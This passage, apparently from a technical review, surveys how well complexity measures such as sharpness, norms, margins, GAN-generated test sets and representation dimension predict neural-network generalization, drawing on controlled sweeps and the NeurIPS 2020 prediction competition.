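An average can also mislead when it combines groups that behave differently. In Simpson's paradox, a trend in the combined data weakens or reverses within each group. The invented sweep used earlier to explain Kendall's tau included a mild case, in which a measure had a positive tau overall but gave the wrong prediction for every change of batch size.

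Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found the paradox in real networks. They examined two sets of networks from the 2020 competition, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN. The networks in each group had the same number of layers but differed in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

They compared two quantities, both computed from the eigenvalues of **W**ᵀ**W** for each layer's weight matrix **W** and then averaged over layers. The first, the log spectral norm, is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. The second, alpha, describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare:

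density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−alpha)

Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter when alpha is 2 and to a sixteenth when alpha is 4. Norm-based bounds suggest that networks with a small spectral norm should generalize better, and the theory that Martin and Mahoney favor, which draws on statistical physics, implies the same for networks with a small alpha.

The table gives Kendall's tau between each quantity and test accuracy for the SVHN networks, so a negative value means that networks with lower values of the quantity tended to have higher test accuracy.

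| Group | Log spectral norm | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers, batch size 1,024 only | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, three batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| Direction of the trend in all groups combined | Negative | Positive |

Within three of the four groups, networks with larger spectral norms were clearly more accurate, the opposite of what one would expect from the bounds, but the trend in the combined data was consistent with the bounds. Alpha's trend matched its theory in every group but contradicted it in the combined data. Someone who saw only the combined data would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both quantities for networks of a given depth.

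The evidence for a reversal is limited. The SVHN set has only 54 networks and three depths, so the combined trend depends largely on where a few groups lie. In the CIFAR-10 set, the spectral norm rose with accuracy both within the groups (tau from 0.41 to 0.73) and in the combined data.

Psi is less vulnerable to this problem than tau, but its final step still averages over hyperparameters, so success on depth can offset failure on dropout. Reporting a separate score for each hyperparameter avoids this. Martin and Mahoney similarly recommend examining depth and the other hyperparameters separately before pooling any networks.

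They also point out that both trends can be correct answers to different questions. The combined trend may help someone choose between a seven-layer and a thirteen-layer network, but only the trend within the group matters to someone tuning dropout in a network of fixed depth.

### One odd setting among thousands

Taking the maximum over thousands of environments also has weaknesses. One reviewer of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues called this standard "only poetically justified" and asked for a formal argument that a worst case is better than an average. Another pointed out that the result depends on how finely the grid is divided and might be quite different with only two widths.

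The second objection is that larger studies tend to make every measure look worse, because adding environments can raise the maximum error but never lower it. A finer grid arguably tests a broader claim, which should be harder to satisfy, but one can't tell from a maximum of 1 whether the measure failed once or a thousand times.

A measure can also fail completely by chance. Suppose 12 usable pairs remain in an environment, formed by three networks from one setting and four from the other. A measure that ranked networks at random would get all 12 wrong about once in 35 times. If all 100 pairs remain, the chance is about 1 in 185,000. A complete failure is therefore much weaker evidence against a measure in the first case than in the second. Among thousands of environments, a weak measure will probably fail completely in a few by accident.

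Dziugaite and colleagues report the 90th percentile alongside the maximum. This is the sign-error that 90% of environments do not exceed, and it is less sensitive to such cases. When they restricted their analysis to SVHN, every measure still had a robust sign-error of 1, but many had a 90th percentile much closer to zero. The path norm had no errors in the SVHN depth environments.

They also examined where the original PAC-Bayes measure failed on SVHN. Only ten depth environments had a sign-error above 0.01, and all ten involved networks with 350 or 400 channels, trained on 6,250 images at one of the two lowest learning rates. These conditions cover four of the 100 combinations of width, learning rate and training-set size. The details suggest that the measure was reliable for depth outside those four combinations, although the maximum sign-error alone would suggest that it was useless.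 The 16 width environments with a sign-error above 0.01 all involved two-block networks with higher learning rates and fewer than 50,000 images.

Another compromise is to average over some settings before taking the maximum. For each specific change, such as going from two to three blocks, Dziugaite and colleagues averaged the sign-error over all values of the other settings. The largest of these averages was well below 1 for some measures, including magnitude-aware flatness and the path norm divided by the margin. These measures failed completely for some combinations of settings, but no single change made them fail across the whole grid. Dziugaite and colleagues consider this a weaker test because averaging can hide failures.

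A worst case can also be more informative than an average. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues used each measure to predict the size of the gap:

predicted gap = *a* × measure + *b*

They chose one *a* and one *b* for all 1,000 settings to minimize the largest mean squared error in any setting. Many measures beat a constant prediction. The largest errors distinguished these measures better than the average errors, which were very similar. The test was generous, however, because they fitted *a* and *b* to the same gaps they then predicted.

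### Choosing a network and explaining generalization

For choosing among trained networks, an average is usually the right standard, provided that it covers the comparisons someone will actually make. A rare failure costs little if the measure helps in most searches. Nakai and colleagues tested this use directly by letting each measure pick one network from a set and calculating

normalized regret = (gap of the chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

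If the gaps in a set range from 20 to 30 points and the measure picks a network with a gap of 21.3, the regret is 0.13. In the main analysis of 26 sets, with gaps measured on corrupted or perturbed images, a magnitude-aware sharpness measure had an average regret of 0.132, compared with 0.394 for picking at random and 0.178 for picking by accuracy on ordinary validation images. The uncertainty ranges for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap, so sharpness may not be better than a validation set. A network with a small gap can also have low accuracy.

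A single average over all hyperparameters is too coarse for tuning any one of them. Someone tuning the learning rate needs to know how well a measure predicts generalization when the learning rate changes, not when weight decay does. The 90th percentile of the measure's error across learning rate changes shows whether bad failures are common enough to worry about.

Explanation requires a stricter standard than average success. If someone proposes that flatness makes networks generalize better, a consistent failure in even one environment within the theory's scope needs an explanation, however well flatness predicts generalization elsewhere. The worst case is useful here mainly for finding such failures. A researcher can then check whether chance or an unusual setting caused the failure, and either revise the theory or narrow its scope. A narrower theory needs a test on new networks, because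 almost any measure will look reliable if one excludes the cases where it failed.

Passing such a test would not prove that a measure causes generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a causal measure would have to predict correctly under every possible intervention, but a sweep includes only a few. For example, a formula that divides by the number of training images can predict the effect of more data in every environment without using the trained weights.

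## Whether one number can do the work or two are needed

Nearly all the measures so far give each network a single number. In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues argued that sharpness alone is not enough and needs to be considered together with the size of the weights.

### The case for a second number

Some of the evidence came from comparing networks trained on random labels with networks trained on true labels. A good measure should predict worse generalization for the networks trained on random labels. Sharpness did so for larger networks, but smaller networks were less sharp when trained on random labels than when trained on true ones.

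They took the remedy from the PAC-Bayes bound described earlier. One version has a term for expected sharpness, the average rise in training error when random noise is added to the weights, and another for the size of the weights relative to that noise. The bound guarantees little unless both terms are low.

Neyshabur and colleagues plotted the bound's two terms, norm and expected sharpness, against each other over a range of noise levels. They did not add the terms together because the bound is loose and its exact form depends partly on how it was proved. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had larger norms than those trained on true labels. The plots also worked better than sharpness alone for networks whose training sets were only partly mislabelled. But like several of the norms, the joint measure did not track the improvement on MNIST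 as width increased beyond 128 hidden units.

### Two numbers multiplied into one

Jiang and colleagues multiplied the weight norm and sharpness into single scores such as |**w**|²/4σ², and removing the norm hardly changed the scores' Psi. Their best measure, magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness, has no separate norm term, although it still depends on the size of the weights because it allows larger changes to larger weights.

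Multiplying the two quantities also fixes how they trade off. A network with a squared norm of 100 and a 1/σ² of 400 gets the same score as one with those values swapped. If sharpness matters more than the norm, the first network should have the larger gap, but the product can't reflect this. Cheng and colleagues therefore asked whether the second number didn't help predict the gap or whether the formula had discarded its information.

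### The Pareto contradiction rate

Their test needs no formula. It assumes only that if one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have the smaller gap. (Complexity here means the second number, such as a norm.) The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which the opposite happens:

contradiction rate = pairs in the wrong order / pairs in which one network is lower on both measures

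Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.55 |

A is lower than B, C and D on both measures and has the smallest gap, so those three pairs are in the right order. C is lower than D on both and has the smaller gap, so that pair is also in the right order. B is lower than D on both but has the larger gap, which is a contradiction. B is less sharp than C but more complex, so that pair doesn't count. One of the five pairs that count is a contradiction, a rate of 20%. Two measures unrelated to the gap would give a rate of about 50%.

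### Sharpness over a larger distance

Cheng and colleagues tested sixteen pairs, made from four sharpness measures and four complexity measures. Two of the sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, adjusted for the size of each weight. These describe the curvature of the loss in an infinitely small neighbourhood of the solution. The other two are finite-scale versions that measure how much the loss actually rises when the weights change noticeably. The finite-scale trace is

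average of [*L*(**w** + σ**ε**) − *L*(**w**)] / σ²

where each entry of **ε** is the absolute value of the corresponding weight multiplied by a standard normal random number. The main results use a σ of 0.5, so a typical weight changes by about half its own size. As σ approaches zero, the quantity approaches half the ordinary adjusted trace.

The two versions can change in opposite directions as a network becomes very confident. For example, a classifier with two classes and one weight *w* might have a loss of ln(1 + e^(−*w*)) on a training image. Doubling *w* from 10 to 20 makes the network more confident without changing any prediction. In the limit of small σ, its sharpness falls from about 0.002 to 0.0000004, because the loss is almost flat where the network is very confident. At a σ of 0.5, some of the random changes are large enough to reverse the prediction, and the sharpness rises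 from about 0.25 to 0.38.

This may be one reason why the infinitesimal measures did poorly. Among the ResNet-18s trained with AdamW, the infinitesimal trace alone ranked 78% of pairs in the wrong order, much worse than guessing.

### Function norm

Three of the complexity measures are familiar: the parameter norm, the path norm and the product of spectral norms, the last two adjusted for depth. The fourth, function norm, uses only the network's outputs on a fixed set of reference images:

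function norm = √[sum over images and classes of (score − that image's average score)²]

Subtracting the average removes a constant that has no effect on the predicted probabilities. If a network gives one image scores of 6, 0 and 0 and another image scores of 1, 4 and 1, both averages are 2. After subtracting 2 from each score, the squares add up to 24 for the first image and 6 for the second, so the function norm is √30, or about 5.5.

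Any two sets of weights that produce the same outputs have the same function norm, whereas rescaling the weights can change their norm without changing the outputs. The function norm also has a loose basis in PAC-Bayes theory, if one measures the divergence between posterior and prior over functions instead of weights. When both distributions are normal with the same spread, and the prior is centred on outputs of zero, this divergence is proportional to the squared function norm.

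### Results in twelve settings

Each setting combines a dataset, an architecture and an optimizer. For each setting, Cheng and colleagues trained 48 to 60 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. This left 24 to 58 networks per setting, 455 in all. The table shows the contradiction rate when the infinitesimal or finite-scale version of the trace is paired with function norm or parameter norm.

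| Networks | Function norm, infinitesimal | Function norm, finite | Parameter norm, infinitesimal | Parameter norm, finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10, SGD* | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| VGG-13 | 8.2% | 2.8% | 13.4% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalization | 4.1% | 1.5% | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalization | 5.4% | 3.4% | 61.0% | 3.0% |
| All four pooled | 4.1% | 2.1% | 65.6% | 29.9% |
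| *CIFAR-10, AdamW* | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 44.1% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| VGG-13 | 18.0% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalization | 32.5% | 6.0% | 42.5% | 10.5% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalization | 28.4% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| *CIFAR-100* | | | | |
| Wide ResNet, SGD | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Wide ResNet, SGD, no batch normalization | 27.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 40.6% | 9.4% | 39.8% | 7.0% |
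| Vision transformer, AdamW, no layer normalization | 16.7% | 12.8% | 24.5% | 39.5% |

The distance over which one measures sharpness often matters a lot. For ResNet-18 without batch normalization, changing it lowers the rate with parameter norm from 49.5%, no better than chance, to 3.4%. The choice between trace and largest eigenvalue usually matters much less. For VGG-13 without batch normalization, replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue changes the parameter-norm results only from 61.0% to 59.0% and from 3.0% to 5.6%.

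Parameter norm does well within many settings but poorly when the four architectures are pooled, where its rate is 29.9% even with finite-scale sharpness. The path norm and spectral norm also do poorly there, at 36.8% and 28.2%, while function norm stays at 2.1%. This is probably because weight norms aren't comparable between ResNet and VGG networks, or between networks with and without batch normalization, whereas all networks' outputs on the same images are on a similar scale.

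Using two measures fails most clearly for the Wide ResNet without batch normalization, where error rates for the sixteen pairs of measures range from 27.7% to 61.8%. Function norm alone puts 29.1% of all pairs of networks in the wrong order, so adding a second measure hardly helps. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether such networks need better versions of the two measures or a third quantity.

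### How many pairs the rate leaves out

A low contradiction rate covers only the pairs on which the two measures agree. The number of excluded pairs follows from the error rates of the single measures, which Cheng and colleagues also report. When the measures agree about a pair, they are both right or both wrong. When they disagree, exactly one is wrong. If *q* is the share of pairs on which they agree, then, apart from ties,

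sharpness error + complexity error = 2*q* × contradiction rate + (1 − *q*)

and therefore

*q* = (1 − sharpness error − complexity error) / (1 − 2 × contradiction rate)

The last column below is calculated from this formula. All rows use the finite-scale trace and networks trained with SGD.

| Networks and complexity measure | Sharpness error | Complexity error | Contradiction rate | Pairs left out |
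|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no batch normalization; parameter norm | 19.1% | 36.4% | 3.4% | 52% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalization; parameter norm | 17.5% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 62% |
| Four architectures pooled; function norm | 36.1% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 46% |
| Four architectures pooled; parameter norm | 36.1% | 39.4% | 29.9% | 39% |
| Wide ResNet, no batch normalization; function norm | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 34% |

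The two best results in the parameter-norm column, 3.4% and 3.0%, cover fewer than half the pairs. In the pooled set, function norm is wrong about 2% of the time when sharpness agrees with it and about 24% of the time when sharpness disagrees. Following function norm whenever the two disagree would give an order for every pair, but the overall error would be 12.0%, the same as for function norm alone. Sharpness helps here by showing which of function norm's predictions are more reliable.

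Requiring two measures to agree lowers the error even when their mistakes are unrelated. If the mistakes of sharpness and function norm were unrelated in the pooled set, the contradiction rate would be about 7%. The actual rate is 2.1%, so the two measures tend to fail on different pairs. For the Wide ResNet without batch normalization, unrelated mistakes would give a rate of about 26%, and the actual rate is higher.

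Linear regression gives better evidence for a second number, because it uses every network. Cheng and colleagues fitted

predicted gap = *a* × sharpness + *b* × complexity + constant

For VGG-13 trained with SGD, R² is 0.82 with finite-scale sharpness alone, 0.30 with function norm alone and 0.97 with both. The path norm, the best single measure in that setting, reaches 0.83. Adding any variable improves a fit to the same data, but with 34 networks an unrelated variable would raise R² from 0.82 by only about 0.006 on average. In the pooled set the gain is smaller, from 0.81 with function norm alone to 0.88 with both.

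The regression can also show that a low contradiction rate is misleading. For VGG-13 without batch normalization, the contradiction rate is only 3.0%, but adding parameter norm raises R² just from 0.70 to 0.72, and the coefficient for the norm is negative. At a given sharpness, larger weights went with smaller gaps, the opposite of what the two-number theory predicts.

### Gaps in loss and the size of the outputs

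These experiments measure the generalization gap in loss rather than error, which may favor function norm. Suppose a two-class network gets 10% of test images wrong, and each time scores the wrong class 10 higher than the right one. These mistakes add about 1.0 to its average test loss. Doubling all its scores changes no predictions but raises that amount to about 2.0. The function norm and the gap in loss both roughly double, while the gap in error stays the same.

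Trained networks can differ in this way because their scores keep growing after they have fitted the training set, so the size of the scores partly reflects how far training went. Cheng and colleagues required a training loss of at most 0.01 but did not stop every network at the same loss, and they did not test training loss as a measure.

The sweep by Jiang and colleagues, who measured the gap in error, gives some reason for doubt. Measures based only on the outputs had a Psi of just 0.12 to 0.15. Wider output margins also went with slightly smaller gaps on average, whereas function norm predicts worse generalization when outputs are larger. The comparison is imperfect because those networks all stopped at nearly the same loss, which limits how much their outputs can differ, and because a margin is not the same as the overall size of the scores. Recomputing the contradiction rates with the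 gap in error would be a more direct check.

### The hyperparameters that were not varied

Within each setting, the sweeps vary only the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. Jiang and colleagues' best sharpness measure predicted the effects of the first three fairly well on its own. The sweeps do not vary dropout or augmentation, whose effects sharpness alone predicts least well.

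Output size may help predict how dropout affects generalization. In the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, stronger dropout usually went with narrower output margins and smaller generalization gaps, so a measure that rises with output size would probably have ordered most pairs of networks that differed in dropout correctly. It would probably have failed on depth, because the deeper networks had wider margins and smaller gaps.

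## Whether predictors hold on other architectures and datasets

Most controlled sweeps use small convolutional networks and one or two datasets. A measure can do well in these sweeps because researchers adjusted it to suit those networks. A stricter test applies the measure to networks its inventors have never seen. Jiang and colleagues organized a public competition using this kind of test at NeurIPS 2020, and several groups have since tried other measures on the same networks.

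### The competition's tasks

Each entrant submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with larger generalization gaps. The program could inspect the layers and weights, but the organizers had removed the dropout layers and left out the optimizer. The rules allowed about five minutes per network.

The 550 networks form eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no task 3. According to one of the entries, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), entrants had tasks 1 and 2 in full, including the test errors, but received only their scores for tasks 4 and 5. Tasks 6 to 9 decided the result, and entrants learned their scores on those only after the competition ended.

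| Task | Access | Networks and dataset | Number | Test accuracy | Hyperparameters varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67–86% | Batch size, weight decay, dropout, width, convolutional blocks, dense layers |
| 2 | Open | Network-in-Network, SVHN | 54 | 70–95% | Batch size, weight decay, dropout, depth |
| 4 | Score only | Convolutional with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 96 | 54–68% | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay, depth, number of weights, whether early or late layers are wider |
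| 5 | Score only | As task 4, without batch normalization | 64 | 25–67% | As task 4 |
| 6 | Hidden | Network-in-Network, Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58–74% | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay, dropout, depth, width |
| 7 | Hidden | Network-in-Network, Oxford Pets | 48 | 45–52% | Batch size, weight decay, dropout, depth, shape of the dense layers |
| 8 | Hidden | VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 90–94% | Learning rate, batch size, dropout, depth, width |
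| 9 | Hidden | Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 32 | 84–93% | Batch size, weight decay, dropout, depth, width |

No task varies the optimizer. Augmentation differs between tasks but not within them, so the competition can't show whether a measure tracks either one.

The organizers ranked entries by the conditional mutual information score, averaged over tasks and multiplied by 100. A measure that ordered 77% of pairs correctly, whichever hyperparameters one held fixed, would score about 23, and one that ordered 68% correctly would score about 10. The score ignores direction, so a measure could do well on two tasks even if high values went with large generalization gaps on one and small gaps on the other. Such a measure couldn't be used to predict which models generalize better on a new dataset where the direction was unknown.

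### The leading entries

Natekar and Sharma won with the product of the Davies-Bouldin index and the error on same-class blends.

The runners-up were Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) with *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. They altered the training images and penalized a network whenever its prediction changed. Because convolutional networks tend to depend on texture, the team reasoned that failing on a flipped image, whose texture is intact, is a worse sign than failing on an image reduced to its edges. Their best version used penalties, chosen by experiment, of 6 for a flip, 3 for an edge map, and 12 for a flip combined with stronger colours.

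Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020) placed third out of 24 with the method in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*. They linked each image to the one with the most similar representation in the second-to-last layer and counted the links between different classes. They used blends of training images instead of the originals to guard against overfitted representations.

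The table compares average scores on the earlier leaderboard with those on the hidden tasks.

| Measure | Earlier leaderboard | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First place: Davies-Bouldin index × blending error | 23.9 | 22.92 |
| Same team: margins on blended images | 38.9 | 13.93 |
| Same team: margins on augmented images | 35.0 | 9.29 |
| Second place: robustness to augmentation | 41.8 | 10.16 |
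| Third place: links between classes | 13.0 | 9.99 |

Mouton cites the organizers' figures, which show the winning solution's score falling 41% and the runner-up's 76%. The 41% seems to compare two different measures, since it matches the drop from the winning team's best earlier score, 38.9, to its final score, 22.92. The winning measure's own score barely changed. Natekar and Sharma used their three final submissions for three different measures, and the one with the lowest leaderboard score won. If they had entered only the measure that scored highest on the leaderboard, they would still have come first, but with a much lower score.

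Lassance and colleagues had a similar result earlier. Their first choice, the largest value of the link measure over the last three layers, scored 32.6 on the open tasks but 0.37 on tasks 4 and 5. They replaced it with the simpler version, then reduced its computation for the final because they feared it would run out of time.

The organizers reviewed the results in *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021). According to Mouton, they singled out measures of robustness to augmentation as especially prone to overfitting, because an alteration that suits one dataset may not suit another. For example, a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3. Some networks had also been trained on altered images, a problem that had led Natekar and Sharma to use blended images instead.

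The winning measure did best on Oxford Flowers, which has 102 classes (43.99), and worst among the hidden tasks on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten (9.24). These scores don't fit Lassance and colleagues' suggestion that the hidden tasks were harder because they had more classes, though that may be true of their own method, which had to spread a limited sample over all the classes. The Fashion-MNIST networks span only about three points of test accuracy, so many pairs are almost tied.

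The same measure's score varied widely between tasks. Sharpness, a familiar measure and one of Natekar and Sharma's baselines, scored 1.77 on task 1 and 15.85 on task 2. The winning measure scored 0.00 on task 1 but 25.86 on task 9, which uses the same dataset as task 1 with a different architecture and augmentation.

### Blends of varying strength

The winning measure blends pairs of images in equal parts. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, instead recorded how accuracy falls as the second image's share rises from zero to a half. They summarized the curve with a score modelled on the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality. With blending strength *s* rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

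score = 2 × ∫₀¹ [*s* − area under the accuracy curve from 0 to *s*] d*s*

A network that always kept the correct label would score 0. If two networks both end at 60% accuracy, one that drops to 60% almost immediately scores 0.4, while one that stays at 100% until halfway and then falls steadily to 60% scores 0.1. Testing only at equal parts would not distinguish them.

Using same-class blends, this score averaged 21.41 over all eight tasks, close to the winning measure's 21.43. Combining it with accuracy on equal blends raised the average to 23.62 overall and to 24.18 on the hidden tasks. This small lead is less impressive than a win in the competition would have been because, as Mouton points out, the hidden networks had become public by then and later studies did not keep them separate while developing their measures. Schiff and colleagues also tried many variants, and the best one depended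 on the architecture. Blending pixels worked best for Network-in-Network, while blending different classes in the first layer worked best for the VGG-like networks.

Margin measures have had mixed results on these networks. One measure listed by Mouton, which is normalized by how tightly the images cluster, had an average score of 27.29 on the first four tasks but 7.55 on the last four. By contrast, the constrained margins of Mouton and colleagues did not score lower on the last four tasks.

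### Accuracy on generated images

The highest scores on these networks come from a substitute test set. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. They trained the GAN on the classifier's own training set, generated new labelled images, and computed

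predicted gap = training accuracy − accuracy on generated images

The table compares its scores with those of earlier methods. The fourth column is the combined score of Schiff and colleagues.

| Task | First place | Second place | Blending curve, combined | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 52.59 | 0.04 | 62.62 |
| 2: Network-in-Network, SVHN | 32.05 | 20.62 | 38.08 | 34.72 |
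| 4: Convolutional with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 31.79 | 57.81 | 33.76 | 52.80 |
| 5: The same without batch normalization | 15.92 | 24.89 | 20.33 | 53.56 |
| 8: VGG-like, Fashion-MNIST | 9.24 | 13.79 | 10.30 | 30.25 |
| 9: Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 25.86 | 11.30 | 33.16 | 33.51 |

Accuracy on generated images scored best on four of the six tasks and never below 30. Zhang and colleagues used default GAN settings throughout instead of tuning the method to the competition. The method also worked across architectures. With one GAN per dataset, the tau between accuracy on generated images and test accuracy was 0.85 for a mixture of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and other networks on CIFAR-10, and 0.80 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On the three sets of networks from the 2018 margin study, the method raised the held-out R² from 0.90 to 0.995, from 0.81 to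 0.92, and from 0.96 to 0.993.

Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets are missing because the GAN did not train well on them without extensive adjustment. They have only 2,040 and 3,680 training images, and their class sizes are uneven. This is a serious practical limitation because a substitute test set would be most useful where labelled images are scarce.

It is surprising that GAN images can predict generalization, because GANs often produce only part of the variety in their training data, and earlier researchers had found their images of limited use for training classifiers. If the generator just copied training images, every classifier would label nearly all of them correctly and the prediction would fail. To explain why it works, Zhang and colleagues compared how classifiers represent training, test and generated images. For each class, they measured the distance between two sets by the differences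 in their average representations and in the spread around those averages. In networks with at least 97% training accuracy, the generated images were closer to the test images than to the training images the GAN had learned from. This is probably because classifiers represent their own training images in an unusual way after fitting them so closely, while generated and test images are both new to them.

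This partly explains why generated images can replace test images, but not why one classifier makes fewer mistakes than another. Mouton and colleagues point out that the method does not link any characteristic of the network to generalization, so it explains no more than an ordinary test set does.

The substitute can also be biased with respect to a hyperparameter. When Zhang and colleagues applied augmentation only to the real images during GAN training, the predictions for CIFAR-100 classifiers trained without augmentation differed substantially from their true accuracy, while those for classifiers trained with augmentation hardly changed. Removing augmentation from the GAN's training, or applying it equally to real and generated images, fixed the problem.

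### Pretrained ImageNet classifiers

The competition networks are small. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, analyzed 52 published ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 million to 306 million weights and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. The main measure is the effective dimension of a layer's representations. If λᵢ is their variance along the *i*th principal direction,

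effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Four equal variances give an effective dimension of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.7, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

The effective dimension of the final representation correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.50, or 0.67 after Yadav removed the linear effect of the logarithm of model size. On CIFAR-10 images, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.75.

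These classifiers don't form a controlled sweep. Newer families tend to be more accurate and also differ in layer design, augmentation and training length, any of which could change the effective dimension. Adjusting for the number of weights doesn't remove these differences. Even a simple layer count had a correlation of 0.64 with ImageNet accuracy, higher than the unadjusted figure for effective dimension, and 0.61 after adjusting for size. Yadav also computed the ImageNet dimensions from validation images, although without their labels, and predicted accuracy rather than the generalization gap.

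Yadav argues that the relationship between effective dimension and accuracy is causal because adding noise to the final representation changes both. In a ResNet-18, noise raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Across three networks and several noise levels, the two changes had a correlation of −0.94. But this is the opposite of the pattern across the 52 classifiers, where higher dimension went with higher accuracy. Noise can also cause mistakes directly. In the opposite test, Yadav kept only 16 of the ResNet-18's 512 principal directions, which lowered the effective dimension by 1.0 and accuracy by 0.02 points. This shows that the network barely needs the other directions, but it doesn't show that effective dimension controls accuracy.

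The correlation also changed sign outside image classification. Across eight language models fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative, a higher final dimension was associated with lower accuracy (correlation −0.96).

### New classes and corrupted images

Chou and colleagues used a more controlled design to study networks that perform similarly on familiar images but differently on new classes. For each architecture and optimizer, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of four learning rates and four weight decay values, using three random starts. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. The new classes came from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

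They compared many quantities, or markers, computed from CIFAR-10 alone:

- test accuracy and the confidence of the outputs
- simple statistics of the representations, such as how many activations are near zero and how strongly they vary together
- neural collapse and the numerical rank of the representations
- Yadav's effective dimension, computed within each class
- the dimension and utility from their own formula, which give more weight to images that matter for separating the classes

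CIFAR-10 accuracy and the simple statistics predicted performance on new classes weakly and inconsistently. The last two kinds of marker predicted it well across architectures, network sizes and both optimizers. Numerical rank usually did too, but it failed in some cases, such as VGG-19 trained with SGD. The successful markers gave similar results when computed from training images, so they did not require held-out data.

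The result did not hold for CIFAR-10 images with added noise, pixelation or changed brightness, where the labels stay the same. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor there, though not in every case. Nakai and colleagues' tests on corrupted images are consistent with this, since their best sharpness measure was not clearly better than validation accuracy for choosing a network. A measure that predicts performance under one kind of shift may therefore be of little use under another.

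Chou and colleagues compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. For 14 architectures, dimension and utility favoured the same set, which was then predicted to do better on each of nine new datasets. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in about a third of those 126 cases. The paper reports 37% for this method, but that figure matches 67 of 180 cases, so it appears to cover all 20 architectures.

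In the published results, the predictions were right in 80 of 99 cases for convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 for vision transformers. They were right for seven of the nine datasets with the smallest transformer, four with the middle one and one with the largest, but three transformers are too few to establish a trend with size. The convolutional cases aren't independent, since eight of the 11 architectures belong to the RegNet family. The two sets of weights also differ in several training choices, so these comparisons can't show which hyperparameter changed the markers.

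Results from controlled sweeps of vision transformers are mixed. Sharpness failed to predict test error among the models from Steiner and colleagues' ImageNet grid, but in Cheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 sweep, predictions from finite-scale sharpness and function norm were usually correct when they agreed. The two sweeps differ in dataset, hyperparameters and measures, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the mixed results. Neither study tested intraclass clustering or constrained margins, two of the more successful measures on small convolutional networks.
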